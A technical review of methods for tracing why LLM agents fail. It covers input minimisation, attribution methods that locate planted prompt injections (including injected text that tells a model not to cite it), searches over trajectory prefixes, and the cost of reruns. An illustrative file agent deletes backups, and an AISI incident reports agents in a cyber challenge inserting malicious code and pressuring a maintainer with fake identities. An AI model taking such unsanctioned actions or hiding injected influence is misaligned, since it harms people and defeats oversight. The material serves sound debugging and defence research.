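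Zhu and colleagues first tested whether models cite accurately. Eleven models answered 12 questions about an invented family tree ten times each, giving 1,320 responses. A judge model rated between 97.5 and 100 per cent of each model's quotations as keeping the original meaning. Exact copies were less common (by about 16 percentage points for one model), mainly because models left out the term at the start of a definition.

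A model can quote a passage accurately without having used it. The next test therefore deleted parts of the text and repeated each question ten times.

| Text the model received | Correct answers, lowest to highest of 11 models |
|---|---|
| Everything | 71.7–100% |
| Everything except the cited pieces | 0–23.3% |
| Only the cited pieces | 100% |
| The cited pieces and a random share of the rest | 78.3–100% |
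| Nothing | 0% |

The 23.3 per cent came from Llama 4 Maverick, which found a longer chain of relatives that led to the same answer. Citations can therefore leave out a second set of pieces that would have produced the same result.

This is good evidence that citations identify the facts a model needs to answer a question. The family-tree questions suit the method, though, because each step of the reasoning uses one stated fact that is easy to quote. A file agent may delete the backups partly because of the casual tone about deleting things in earlier turns, and it would have no particular sentence to cite for that.

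### From 502 paragraphs to three

In the first case study, Zhu and colleagues planted errors in a family description of 42 pieces, with 16 definitions of relationships and 26 facts about marriages and parentage. The model gave a wrong answer and cited 13 pieces. Binary partitioning reduced these to a 1-minimal set of seven, which included the planted errors even though the questions did not ask about them directly.

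The second case came from an AWS service that checks whether staff have entered contract terms correctly. The service kept reporting that account numbers differed when they were the same. The model cited 21 of the 502 paragraphs in the input, and 28 runs reduced these to three. One was an instruction that 12-digit account numbers "should strictly match". The other two contained the account number as it appeared in the contract and in the data. The model had treated a number with hyphens as different from the same number without them.

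The study does not give K or N for this search. The search used 28 runs in total, and testing two candidates at 20 runs each would take 40, so it can have repeated each test only a few times, if at all. Using so few repeats was reasonable because the failure occurred consistently, but the case does not show how well the threshold works on an intermittent failure.

Zhu and colleagues then gave the full input, the three pieces and the wrong output to Amazon Q Developer CLI, a coding agent. The agent changed two lines of the instructions, or 36 tokens out of 29,516, so that the service compared the meaning of the numbers instead of their format. The service's developers had made much the same correction by hand and added examples. Zhu and colleagues report no trial in which the agent received only the full input, so it is unclear how much the minimisation helped.

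Suspiciousness scoring helped address an intermittent failure. The service had to extract the amounts a customer had committed to spend, and ten runs on one input gave three different answers. The scores pointed to an instruction to look in the main contract "or in the contract amendments", and to a passage in the main contract that stated an amount. Nothing specified which document took precedence. Given the five highest-scoring pieces and the original input, Amazon Q added a 37-token rule that amendments override the main contract. All ten runs then gave the right answer and cited the same pieces, whereas before the change the most common set of citations had appeared in six of the ten runs. Ten successes in ten runs are a clear improvement, but are still compatible with a true success rate as low as 74 per cent.

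### A suspiciousness table for the file agent

The suspiciousness score compares how often the model cites a piece in failing and in passing runs:

score(s) = F_s / F − P_s / P

Here F and P are the numbers of failing and passing runs, and F_s and P_s are the numbers of those runs in which the model cites piece s. The score ranges from −1 to 1. A high score suggests that the piece misled the model, while a strongly negative score suggests that it contains something useful that the model overlooked when it failed.

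Suppose the file agent runs ten times on its full input and deletes the backups in six of those runs. Its citations might look like this.

| Piece | Cited in 6 failing runs | Cited in 4 passing runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6: file that describes the backups as temporary | 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5: unrelated tool output | 2 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 3: permission to delete without asking | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 4 and 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
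| 7: listing of the downloads folder | 1 | 3 | −0.58 |

The score correctly ranks piece 6 first, but it gives piece 3 the same score as four pieces that the agent never cited. The agent relies on the permission in piece 3 in every run, and in passing runs it uses that permission to empty the downloads folder. Pieces 3 and 6 cause the deletion only together, but of the two, only piece 6 scores highly, because its citations differ between failing and passing runs. A developer who kept the two highest-scoring pieces would get {5, 6}, which leads to the deletion in only 20 per cent of runs.

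The negative score for piece 7 is also misleading. The agent cites the downloads listing because it has already decided to free up space there, so removing the listing would not change the failure probability.

Chance also causes errors when there are many pieces and few runs. Suppose three runs fail and seven pass, and the model has a 50 per cent chance of citing each of 21 irrelevant pieces in any given run. The chance that at least one of these pieces scores 0.86 or more is then about 15 per cent.

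The table assumes that a failure check labelled the runs. If a majority vote labelled them instead, the deletion would count as correct because it is more common. This would reverse the sign of every score, so the harmless downloads listing would become the most suspicious piece, and the mislabelled file would look like something the agent should have read more carefully. When the failure probability is 60 per cent, deletions are the majority in about 63 per cent of sets of ten runs and the minority in only 17 per cent.

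Zhu and colleagues appear to make this mistake in their illustration of the score. The question is whether an AWS function must belong to the same account as the registry that stores its image. Seven of the ten runs answer "yes", and those seven count as passing, although the paper elsewhere gives "no" as the correct answer. A developer investigating an unsafe action can usually avoid the vote, because the failure check already shows which runs were unsafe.

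### Limits of cited reasoning

In binary partitioning, Zhu and colleagues write the beginning of the model's reply themselves, quote only the pieces in the chosen subset, and let the model continue to an answer. They describe no change to the text before the reply, so the model can apparently still read every piece, including those the subset leaves out.

This can make the set of pieces needed to trigger the failure look smaller than it is. If the file agent's reply begins by quoting only piece 6, the agent can still see the user's permission in piece 3 and may delete the backups as often as before. The search would then drop piece 3 and return {6}, although an input containing only piece 6 leads to the deletion in 20 per cent of runs. The test with 11 models did delete text, so it supports discarding uncited pieces. It does not confirm that the seven pieces in the family-tree case or the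 three in the contract case would cause the failure by themselves.

The technique also requires an interface that lets a developer write the start of the model's reply. Some hosted models don't accept this, and a provider can withdraw the option, so developers need to check each model. Developers who run the model's weights themselves can always do it. Deleting the text works with any model and tests whether the failure still occurs without it, which is what minimisation is meant to establish.

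A deeper problem is that a model's stated reasoning may be unfaithful, giving plausible reasons that did not determine the answer. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this and hope that compulsory citations will reduce it. In *TracLLM*, Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) tested how well citations work under attack by planting instructions in long documents and asking the model which passages supported its answer. For a set of documents built from Wikipedia paragraphs, 22 per cent of the passages that Llama-3.1-8B cited contained planted text. GPT-4o's figure was 74 per cent, but it fell to 56 per cent when the planted text also told the model not to cite it. For false statements planted in search results, the same instruction reduced GPT-4o's figure from 88 to 50 per cent.

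Markers also change the input under investigation. An agent that has to justify each step with quotations may act more carefully than it did in the original run. So the developer has to measure the failure rate again with the markers in place before relying on the citations.

### Running the model on random parts of the input

A developer can estimate a piece's influence without asking the model about it. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) removes random parts of the input and measures how the probability of the original response changes.

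1. Choose a random subset of the sentences, keeping each with a probability of one half.
2. Compute the probability p that the model would write the recorded response after reading only this subset. This takes one pass through the network, with no random sampling.
3. Convert p to ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better.
4. After 32 to 256 subsets, fit a linear model that gives each sentence a weight and predicts the converted probability from the sum of the weights of the sentences present.
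5. Rank the sentences by weight.

The fitting method, Lasso, penalises large weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. This lets it work with fewer subsets than sentences if only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 subsets were enough for a text of 98 sentences, two of which accounted for most of the response. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the text, those instructions ranked first more than 95 per cent of the time.

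These passes take less compute than agent runs, but they measure the probability of one exact response. The file agent can give many different explanations before deleting the backups, and removing a piece of the input may make one explanation less likely without affecting the deletion. A developer could score only the final delete command, but the usual calculation then holds the earlier part of the response fixed. If the agent has already written there that it will delete the backups, the command stays likely whatever the developer removes from the input.

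The method also needs full access to the probabilities that the model assigns to tokens, which is why *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) ran ContextCite on a local server. For closed models, Wang and colleagues' TracLLM can instead compare the wording of each new output with that of the original.

An agent developer could keep the random subsets and replace the probability with the failure check, running each subset once in the ordinary way and labelling the run pass or fail. A piece's weight is roughly the failure rate of the runs that include it minus the failure rate of the runs that don't. For pieces 3 and 6 this difference is 0.2, since half of the runs that contain one of them also contain the other. After 200 runs the standard error is about 0.06, so both pieces should stand out. The same runs also provide weights for all the other pieces.

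The table compares this with two simpler ways of scoring a piece, assuming the failure probability is 60 per cent when the condition in the first column holds and 20 per cent otherwise.

| The failure needs | Drop when one piece leaves the full input | Rise when one piece is present alone | Average effect over random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two pieces | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Either of two pieces | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

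Testing each piece alone misses pieces that act only jointly, and removing each piece from the full input misses pieces that can replace one another. Testing random subsets detects both, but the signal weakens quickly as more pieces have to be present together. If the deletion needed five pieces, a subset with one of them would contain the other four only one time in 16. The average effect would be 0.025, and it would take nearly 10,000 runs for that to reach three standard errors. Keeping each piece with a probability of 90 per cent instead of 50 would reduce this to about 250 runs, but it would make pieces that can replace each other harder to detect, because both would rarely be absent at once.

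### Locating planted text

Most comparisons of ranking methods use planted text so that the experimenter knows which pieces are responsible. Wang and colleagues developed TracLLM to make ranking practical for long documents. It divides the document into a few groups of passages, scores each group, keeps the five with the highest scores, splits each of those in half, and repeats until each group is a single passage. A group's score combines its effect alone, the effect of removing it, and its average effect when it joins other groups in random order.

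A later method uses attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on each earlier one. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) adds up the weights from the response to each passage. It counts only the five tokens in a passage that receive the most attention, because the rest are mostly noise. It also repeats the measurement on 30 random subsets, each containing 40 per cent of the passages. Otherwise, several planted passages with the same effect would divide the attention between them, and each would look less important than it is.

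The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on one set of documents that averaged 11,214 words. The experimenters planted an instruction in each document five times, and each method had to return five passages of 100 words. Precision is the share of returned passages that contained planted text. Recall is the share of passages with planted text that the method returned. The number of passes for TracLLM is an estimate from its algorithm and default settings.

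| Method | Passes through the model | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model cites its sources | 1 response | 0.22 | 0.17 | 2.2 |
| Remove one passage at a time | about 113 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 192.1 |
| Each passage alone | about 113, all short | 0.94 | 0.77 | 4.2 |
| ContextCite | 500 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 410.7 |
| TracLLM | about 1,000, many short | 0.94 | 0.77 | 403.7 |
| AT2 (trained attention weights) | 1, after training | 0.87 | 0.71 | 2.6 |
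| AttnTrace | 30 | 0.99 | 0.81 | 21.7 |

Recall stays below 1 even for the best methods because some planted instructions ran across two passages, so there were more than five passages to find. Removing one passage at a time did badly because the other four copies of the instruction still worked. ContextCite's precision is well below the 95 per cent that Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported, but they measured only whether planted text ranked first. The comparison comes from the developers of two of the competing methods.

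*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) introduced AT2, which learns once from random removals how informative each part of the attention mechanism is, then ranks the pieces of new inputs with little computation. What it learned did not always carry over. In finding false statements planted in search results for one set of questions, AT2 had a precision of 0.66, compared with 0.87 for a plain average of the attention weights.

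In the table, testing each passage alone matched TracLLM in about a hundredth of the time because every copy of the instruction was sufficient by itself. Wang and colleagues also planted pairs of texts that changed GPT-4o-mini's answer only in combination. Testing passages alone found 14 per cent of these planted instructions and 36 per cent of the false statements, whereas TracLLM found 95 and 91 per cent. AttnTrace did at least as well as TracLLM in a similar test on Llama-3.1-8B, with recall of 0.98 and 0.99. The file agent's permission and mislabelled file are also a pair that takes effect only in combination.

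Attention weights are not available for closed models, so AttnTrace has a small open model read the input and the closed model's response. With Llama-3.1-8B in this role and three planted instructions per document, recall was 0.92 for responses from GPT-5. This works for planted instructions that most models would react to, but it may work less well when only the closed model has the weakness that caused the failure.

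*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a trained detector instead of measuring influence. The detector recognises text that contains planted instructions, and a binary search finds the shortest opening part of the input that it flags. For 100 segments, this takes about seven calls to the detector. The program sets aside the last segment of that part and repeats the search until the detector no longer flags the rest. A further step looks for planted data that comes after the instructions. The binary search relies on monotonicity, meaning that if the detector flags an opening part, it must also flag any longer one.

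Jia and colleagues report that the method was accurate against eight known attacks and eight they designed to evade it. It does not rerun the agent, so the agent's nondeterminism adds no work. But a detector of planted instructions would probably find nothing in the file agent's input, because piece 3 is a genuine message from the user and piece 6 is a false description. In the AttnTrace study, Wang and colleagues likewise point out that PromptLocate does not cover planted misinformation. They also found that DataSentinel, the detector PromptLocate builds on, flagged every long document, including the clean ones. When they gave it only the three passages that AttnTrace ranked highest, the false alarm rate fell to 6 per cent, and it missed 0 to 21 per cent of successful attacks, depending on the type.

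Research in 2026 has moved from documents to agents. *DriftNet* (2026) locates planted text in recorded trajectories of 3 to 11 steps without access to the model's internals. *AgentTracer* (2026) groups an agent's tool calls by purpose and looks for a group that doesn't match the user's request. This check might miss the file agent's deletion, since deleting backups does free up storage.

*Tokengeist* (2026) applies ContextCite to agents' conversations and shows that its default of 64 random subsets can be too few. The conversations in one collection had a median of 77 sentences, and 64 subsets can't determine 77 weights unless most are zero. Each ranking also took 64 passes over the conversation, compared with one for attention-based methods. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few calls are enough to approximate the effect of removing each passage individually.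 An approximation that needs fewer calls would still miss passages that can replace one another, because removing any one of them alone has an effect close to zero.

### Checking a ranking with real runs

Researchers often test a ranking by removing the top pieces and checking whether the failure stops. In the AttnTrace experiments, removing the five highest-ranked passages reduced the success rate of planted instructions against GPT-5 from 60 per cent to zero. TracLLM gave similar results on a healthcare agent that retrieved 50 records from memory, three of them malicious. Removing the five highest-ranked records reduced the success rates of five attacks from 74–93 per cent to at most 7 per cent.

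Minimisation needs the opposite test, in which the developer keeps only the top-ranked pieces and checks that the failure still occurs. Removing piece 6 from the file agent's input lowers the failure probability from 60 to 20 per cent, so a ranking with only piece 6 at the top would pass the removal test, even though the failure would disappear if the developer kept only that piece.

A developer can therefore use the ranking to choose the first candidate. The search keeps only the top few pieces, runs the result 20 times, and applies the usual acceptance rule. If the candidate fails the rule, the search keeps twice as many pieces and tries again. For the file agent, {5, 6} would almost certainly fail the rule. Doubling to four pieces, with ties going to pieces the agent cited, gives {3, 5, 6} and one other, which passes the rule 87 per cent of the time. ddmin can then start from four pieces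 instead of eight.

If the input has 500 pieces and the first candidate contains four of them, even a useless ranking adds only seven tests before the search returns to the full input. When several pieces could each play the same part in the failure, the ranking also affects which of them the search keeps.

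## Finding the turn at which the failure became likely

When an agent fails after dozens of steps, a developer can investigate when the failure became likely by cutting the trajectory off after a chosen step, restoring the files and messages as they were then, and letting the agent continue. The aim is to find the shortest prefix after which the agent usually fails. Delta debugging, which removes pieces from anywhere in the input, doesn't identify this prefix, even when a ranking gives the search a better starting point.

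A trajectory of 40 steps has only 41 prefixes, counting the empty one, but about a trillion possible selections of steps. Cutting only from the end also avoids stale replies, but it keeps every irrelevant step before the cut.

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *VERSE*, shortened failed coding trajectories by removing steps from any point in them. Their program reran subsets of the steps and kept a small subset that still produced the same error. The median trajectory shrank from 129 steps to eight. Those eight steps show which actions together reproduce the error, but not when the agent became likely to take them. A prefix search on the same trajectory might return the first 40 steps, most of them irrelevant, and show that the error became likely at step 40.

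### The failure probability of a prefix

The prefix failure probability F_k is the probability that the agent fails when it continues from the state after step k. To estimate it, the developer restores that state, lets the agent continue 20 times with fresh random draws, and counts the failures. F_0 is the failure probability of the original input. Once the unsafe action has happened, F_k is 1.

From any prefix, the agent may take several different next steps, and each leads to a longer prefix with its own failure probability. The current value is the average of these possible next values:

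F_k = Σ Pr(s) · F(prefix k followed by s), summed over every possible next step s,

where Pr(s) is the chance that s comes next. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. It requires each continuation to have the same tools and the same remaining step limit as the original run.

Suppose F_2 is 0.15 for the file agent. In one continuation out of six, the agent next opens a file that wrongly describes the backups as temporary, then deletes the backups 60 per cent of the time. In the other five, it looks elsewhere and deletes them 6 per cent of the time. The average is 0.60 × 1/6 + 0.06 × 5/6 = 0.15.

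The failure probability therefore does not tend to rise during a run. It rises when the next step is worse than this agent's average and falls when the step is better. But developers mostly investigate failed runs, where it must reach 1. Of the continuations that end in deletion, two in three went through the mislabelled file, so their failure probability after step 3 averages 0.42, compared with 0.15 across all continuations. Every failed run that started below 1 contains at least one step that raised the probability, even if that step was an ordinary choice with an unlucky result.

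### A ten-step run

In the run below, the user says in the opening request that the agent does not need to ask before deleting anything. The values are invented, and the threshold is 0.5.

| Step | What happens | F_k after the step | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user asks for 50 GB of free space | 0.20 | |
| 1 | The agent lists the disk, where the backups are the largest folder | 0.25 | +0.05 |
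| 2 | It lists the downloads folder and finds old installers | 0.15 | −0.10 |
| 3 | It opens a file that describes the backups as temporary | 0.60 | +0.45 |
| 4 | It looks at the backups and finds one made yesterday | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| 5 | It empties the downloads folder, which frees only 30 GB | 0.45 | +0.10 |
| 6 | It searches for other large files and finds none | 0.55 | +0.10 |
| 7 | It writes a plan to delete the backups | 0.85 | +0.30 |
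| 8 | It rereads the user's request | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| 9 | It looks up the exact path of the backup folder | 0.95 | +0.15 |
| 10 | It deletes the backups | 1.00 | +0.05 |

Bisection keeps one prefix below the bar and one above it, and repeatedly tests the prefix halfway between them. Starting from steps 0 and 10, it tests step 5, which is below the bar, then steps 7 and 6, which are both above it, so the search ends at step 6 after three tests. At 20 continuations per test, this takes 60 runs, compared with 180 for testing all nine intermediate steps.

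The failure probability does cross the threshold at step 6, but it had already crossed it at step 3, where it rose more than four times as much. Bisection always finds a crossing, but it is certain to find the first one only if the failure probability stays above the threshold after reaching it.

Sampling adds further uncertainty. Under the rule of ten failures in 20, step 5 counts as above the bar 41 per cent of the time, and the search then moves to the first half of the run. Repeated many times on this trajectory, bisection would report step 6 in 44 per cent of attempts, step 3 in 36 per cent and step 7 in 15 per cent. Testing steps 3, 6 and 9 first would make the early crossing easier to detect, but would still miss a rise and fall between two of those steps.

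Crossing the threshold does not make the failure inevitable either. From step 3, the agent still leaves the backups alone in 40 per cent of continuations.

### Delta-minimal failing prefixes

A threshold of 0.5 is useless for an agent that fails nine times in ten from the start, because every prefix may be above it. *Before the Fall*, listed on the website of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes a method called Δ-Minimal Failing Prefixes, which compares the failure probability from each prefix with that from the initial state. A natural way to formalise this is to find the smallest k at which F_k − F_0 is at least a chosen margin Δ. In the ten-step run, a margin of 0.3 gives the same threshold of 0.5.

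In the experiments, agents built on Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models, which ran locally on a single GPU, attempted 120 tasks through four tool interfaces. The tasks involved calendars, refunds and orders, files and e-mail, and inventories. To check the replay program, the researchers first planted persistent faults, which should cause failures that the method can detect. They then applied the method to natural failures and to runs with milder planted faults, which altered the agent's evidence, memory or tool arguments without directly causing a forbidden change of state.

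| Runs | Failure arose mid-run | Failure present from the start | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 natural failures | 13 | 5 | 7 |
| 50 runs with mild planted faults | 7 | 20 | 23 |

With only 25 natural failures, the share that arose mid-run could plausibly be anywhere from about 34 to 70 per cent. Still, the five failures that were present from the start need a different response from the other 20. A developer would find no fatal step in those five runs, because the agent could not do the task reliably to begin with.

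A run is unstable when replaying it gives no consistent answer. *Before the Fall* reports this as a result in its own right and argues against forcing every failure into a root-cause prefix. In the ten-step run, for example, if nine of 20 continuations from step 5 fail, the true failure probability could plausibly be anywhere between 26 and 66 per cent, a range that includes the bar. If the program had to name a step anyway, the developer might repair the wrong part of the agent. More continuations would settle some of these cases, but not those in which the failure probability crosses the bar several times or rises to it so gradually that no step stands out.

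Researchers often build test data by inserting an error at a known step and treating that step as the cause of the failure. The planted faults also show a problem with this method, since only seven of the 50 runs had a failure that clearly became likely partway through. Agents can also recover from mistakes. In one set of tests with Llama 4 Maverick, *Prefix Executability* (2026) found that 138 of 190 episodes containing an invalid step still reached their goal.

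### Measured curves for a coding agent

*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (Shen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the chance of success changed during 47 failed runs of a coding agent. The agent used Qwen3.6-27B to fix real issues in open-source projects, and a fix counted as a success if it passed the project's own tests.

They first ran 150 tasks eight times each and chose failed runs from tasks with two to six successes. This left only 21 tasks. Of the others, the agent solved 77 every time and never solved 28. A run on a task the agent never solves has no turning point.

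For each selected run, the program made eight continuations from every fifth step, or every tenth after step 50. Where neighbouring estimates differed by at least 0.25, it bisected the interval between those steps, for up to three intervals per run. It then raised the number of continuations to 32 on either side of the largest drop. Each curve took an average of 331 continuations, including about 55 that tested steps chosen by judge models.

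In 17 of the 47 runs, at least half of the loss happened in one drop, while in the other 30 it was spread over several. Only two curves showed a recovery too large for sampling noise to explain, which suggests that the double crossing in the ten-step run may be unusual for coding failures. However, most points had only eight continuations, so a moderate rise and fall would go unnoticed.

The largest drop in the success rate usually came early, at a median of 28 per cent of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent succeeded in nine of 32 continuations from step 5 and none of 32 from step 6. At step 6 it only ran a harmless file search, but it had decided to look for the fault in the wrong class, and it kept looking there.

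Even with this many continuations, the search often missed the exact step. When Shen and colleagues simulated it on their measured curves, it found the step with the largest drop in 28 per cent of trials, and came within three steps of it in 47 per cent. They were more confident about the point of no return, the earliest step from which success stays very unlikely. To certify it, they required the upper confidence limit on the success rate to be below 15 per cent, for which 24 continuations without a success are enough. They found such a point in all 47 runs.

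For 30 runs, the curves also predicted a step at which starting again would be better than continuing. Shen and colleagues made 240 fresh attempts with the remaining step budget, and 39 per cent succeeded, compared with an estimated 26 per cent for continuing.

Unsafe actions may produce different curves, partly because a step limit affects their count differently. In this experiment, 31 per cent of continuations ran out of steps, and each counted as a failure. If the failure is deleting the backups, an agent that runs out of steps first counts as safe, so a tight limit would lower the failure probability instead of raising it.

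### Reading the log instead

Rerunning an agent hundreds of times is expensive, so in much of the research on failure attribution, a person or a language model reads the log to find the faulty step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the target as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. This differs from the step that most raised the probability of failure, because a reader judges whether a step was wrong instead of measuring its effect on the outcome by rerunning the agent.

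The best-known test is Who&When, introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). Experts labelled logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Huo and colleagues describe its three reading strategies, in which a model reads the whole log at once, goes through it step by step, or repeatedly chooses which half contains the error. The last resembles bisection, but without rerunning anything. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), the best method named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent, and some methods did worse than chance.

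More recent benchmarks use longer and more realistic logs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) presents Traverse, which covers software engineering, computer use and science. Its failures arose naturally, and people verified the first mistake in each. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also gives credit for answers within a fixed distance of the labelled step. This measure suits minimisation because a near miss can still narrow the range of steps to rerun.

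Newer models have not solved the problem. Shen and colleagues gave the Traverse instructions to four OpenAI models and compared their answers with the measured curves. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software-engineering background did the same task on a subset of the runs. All six also saw ten successful runs without knowing that those runs had succeeded.

| Reader | Failed runs in which it found no mistake | Successful runs in which it found a mistake | Tested labels with no drop in the chance of success |
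|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 of 47 | 8 of 10 | 30 of 46 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 of 47 | 4 of 10 | 21 of 36 |
| OpenAI o3 | 13 of 47 | 3 of 10 | 26 of 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 of 30 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 12 |
| Human | 7 of 30 | 1 of 10 | 5 of 10 |

Only seven of the 188 answers from the four OpenAI models matched the step with the largest measured drop. That count understates the models' accuracy, because the search for that step is itself often wrong. The last column is better evidence, since it comes from direct tests just before and just after each labelled step. These tests used at least 16 continuations on each side, so they would miss a true drop of 0.1 about a third of the time. They would rarely miss a drop of 0.3, and most of the labelled steps clearly did not have a drop that large.

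In the Matplotlib run, three of the judge models chose step 17, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed, but the agent had already stopped succeeding by step 6. Agreement between judges is also weak evidence that they are right. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra chose the same answer in 52 of 57 runs, but they are closely related models, and both tended to find mistakes in successful runs.

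A quick reading can still save reruns if it is right often enough. Suppose a trajectory has 128 steps and crosses the bar once. Bisection needs seven tests. Checking a label near the middle takes two, one just before the labelled step and one just after it. If the crossing is there, the search ends. Otherwise, the two tests show which half contains it, and the search takes about eight tests in total. Reading first therefore reduces the average number of tests if the label is right more than about one time in six.

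The 14.2 per cent for Who&When falls slightly short of this. In the VERSE study, Wang and colleagues found that a language model named a planted faulty step or one next to it 57.3 per cent of the time. That would save many tests, even with a few extra to check the neighbouring steps, but planted faults are probably easier to spot than natural ones. In Shen and colleagues' simulations on natural failures, GPT-6.1 Sol's label marked a drop of at least 0.25 in only 40 of 940 trials. Checking the label first reduced the average number of continuations from 276 to 255 and did not improve accuracy.

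Reading the log is a better way to decide where the search should end than to identify the step at which the failure became likely. A developer can see from the log that the file agent planned to delete the backups at step 7, so they can test the prefix ending there first and, if its failure rate is above the threshold, ignore everything after it. The failure will usually have become likely some steps before the first visible sign. Vaughan (2026) summarises a study in which Zhao and colleagues annotated 1,794 coding trajectories by hand and placed the decisive error at a median of step 7 and the first observable signal at step 16. Those positions also come from people reading logs, so they are a rough guide.

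Readings of logs are also more useful when combined. Who&When's three strategies were unreliable on single logs, but across its hand-built systems they all correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often. A developer with hundreds of failures could use such counts to decide which part of the system to investigate first.

*REFLECT*, another paper on ICML's website, combines the two approaches. A model identifies a step that may be faulty and proposes a correction. A controlled replay then tests whether the correction changes the outcome, and the method uses the result to revise its attribution. On all four benchmarks in the paper, this was more accurate than other methods that used the same model as reader.

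### Restorable state and delayed effects

A prefix search works only if the developer can restore the agent's state as it was after each step being tested, for example from saved snapshots. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) rebuilds a coding agent's state by rerunning its saved steps. This needs no snapshots but relies on the same commands having the same effects each time.

Shen and colleagues checked that assumption by comparing each command's new output and file changes with the recording, ignoring expected differences such as times and temporary file names. Of 94 trajectories, 70 matched throughout. They discarded the other 24, which mostly differed because a command printed random or unordered values. These agents worked in isolated containers with no network, so there were no outside services to restore. A hosted model's hidden reasoning may also be missing from the log, so the restored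 agent would lack something that influenced the original one.

Even a perfect curve can mislead readers about which text mattered. In the ten-step run, the user's permission is part of the opening request, so every prefix contains it. The curve therefore shows a rise of 0.45 for the file at step 3 and none for the permission, although the file might have had no effect without the permission.

The same thing happens when an instruction arrives partway through. Suppose the failure probability is 60 per cent if the agent has both the permission and the mislabelled file, and 20 per cent otherwise. When the user gives permission, the agent has a one-in-ten chance of opening the file later. The permission then raises the failure probability from 20 to 24 per cent, too small a rise to detect with 20 continuations, and opening the file raises it from 24 to 60. If the replay program feeds the recorded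 user turns back in, the four-point rise disappears, because every continuation from an earlier prefix also receives the permission.

The developer can find such delayed causes by holding the prefix fixed and changing only the text that the agent sees. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) does this when an agent may have failed because information was missing or buried. It edits the context at one decision and compares new samples from the original and edited versions, which avoids the unrelated differences that would build up in a rerun of the whole task. For the file agent, the developer would restore the state after step 3, remove the permission from the opening request, and let the agent continue 20 times. If about four continuations end in deletion instead of about twelve, the permission was necessary for most of the risk that the curve linked to the file.

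## The cost of repeated runs and how to lower it

Each candidate in the file-agent search takes 20 runs to judge, and so does each prefix in the search for a turning point. The cost of a search is

total cost = candidates tested × runs per candidate × cost per run.

Testing 16 candidates for the file agent at 20 runs each takes 320 runs. Measuring the original input's failure probability and checking the final result add at least 40 more. The *DDOR* searches needed about 11 to 18 calls per prompt because they ran each candidate once.

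The cost per run depends heavily on how many steps the agent takes. An agent normally resends its whole history to the model at every step, so billed tokens grow faster than the number of steps. Suppose the file agent starts with 10,000 tokens of input and each step adds 1,000. A run of three model calls uses 33,000 input tokens, and a run of 40 calls uses 1.18 million. These are close to the lowest and highest averages that Hutter and Pradel cite for real agents. Prices differ widely between models, so the table assumes a round $2 per million input tokens. It leaves out output tokens, which usually cost more each but are fewer.

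| | Short run (3 calls) | Long run (40 calls) |
|---|---|---|
| One run | $0.07 | $2.36 |
| File-agent search, 320 runs | $21 | $755 |
| Hierarchical search of the 18,000-word input, 1,840 runs | $121 | $4,342 |

Time can matter as much as money. If each model call takes ten seconds, 320 long runs take about 36 hours one after another, or under two hours with 20 running at a time. Restoring the environment and using a judge model to check each run add to both the time and the cost.

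### Rare failures

A failure with probability p appears at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 per cent chance of seeing it, the developer needs

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p),

which is close to 3/p when p is small. A failure that occurs in 1 per cent of runs needs 299. At that rate the 16 candidates would take 4,784 runs, or about $11,300 for long runs at the assumed price.

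Seeing one failure in 299 runs is also weak evidence that a candidate is good. If the agent fails in 0.1 per cent of runs on a candidate that lacks the pieces that matter, it has about a 26 per cent chance of failing at least once in 299 runs. Requiring two failures, as the earlier rule for rare actions did, reduces the chance of accepting a bad candidate but takes even more runs.

The *Incident Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how often a serious failure occurred across repeated runs. In July 2026, AISI gave agents a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, with open internet access and the developers' misuse filters switched off. In ten runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve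 it, but the maintainer refused.

The overall rate of 8.2 per cent combines very different models. The last column of the table gives the result of the formula above for each observed rate.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 36 |
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 13 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 104 |
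| The other five | 44 | 0 | 0% | unknown |

A developer could use these figures to plan a search on Mythos 5, but they are hardly enough to plan one on GPT-5.6 Sol. Its one failure in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 0.1 to about 15 per cent. Even that range assumes the runs were independent, which they were not, because one agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI also found that a misconfigured prompt had led some agents to believe that the task had no permitted solution. A minimisation search would have to remove anything agents left behind between runs. It would also need simulated websites, because repeating this failure hundreds of times on the open internet would be dangerous.

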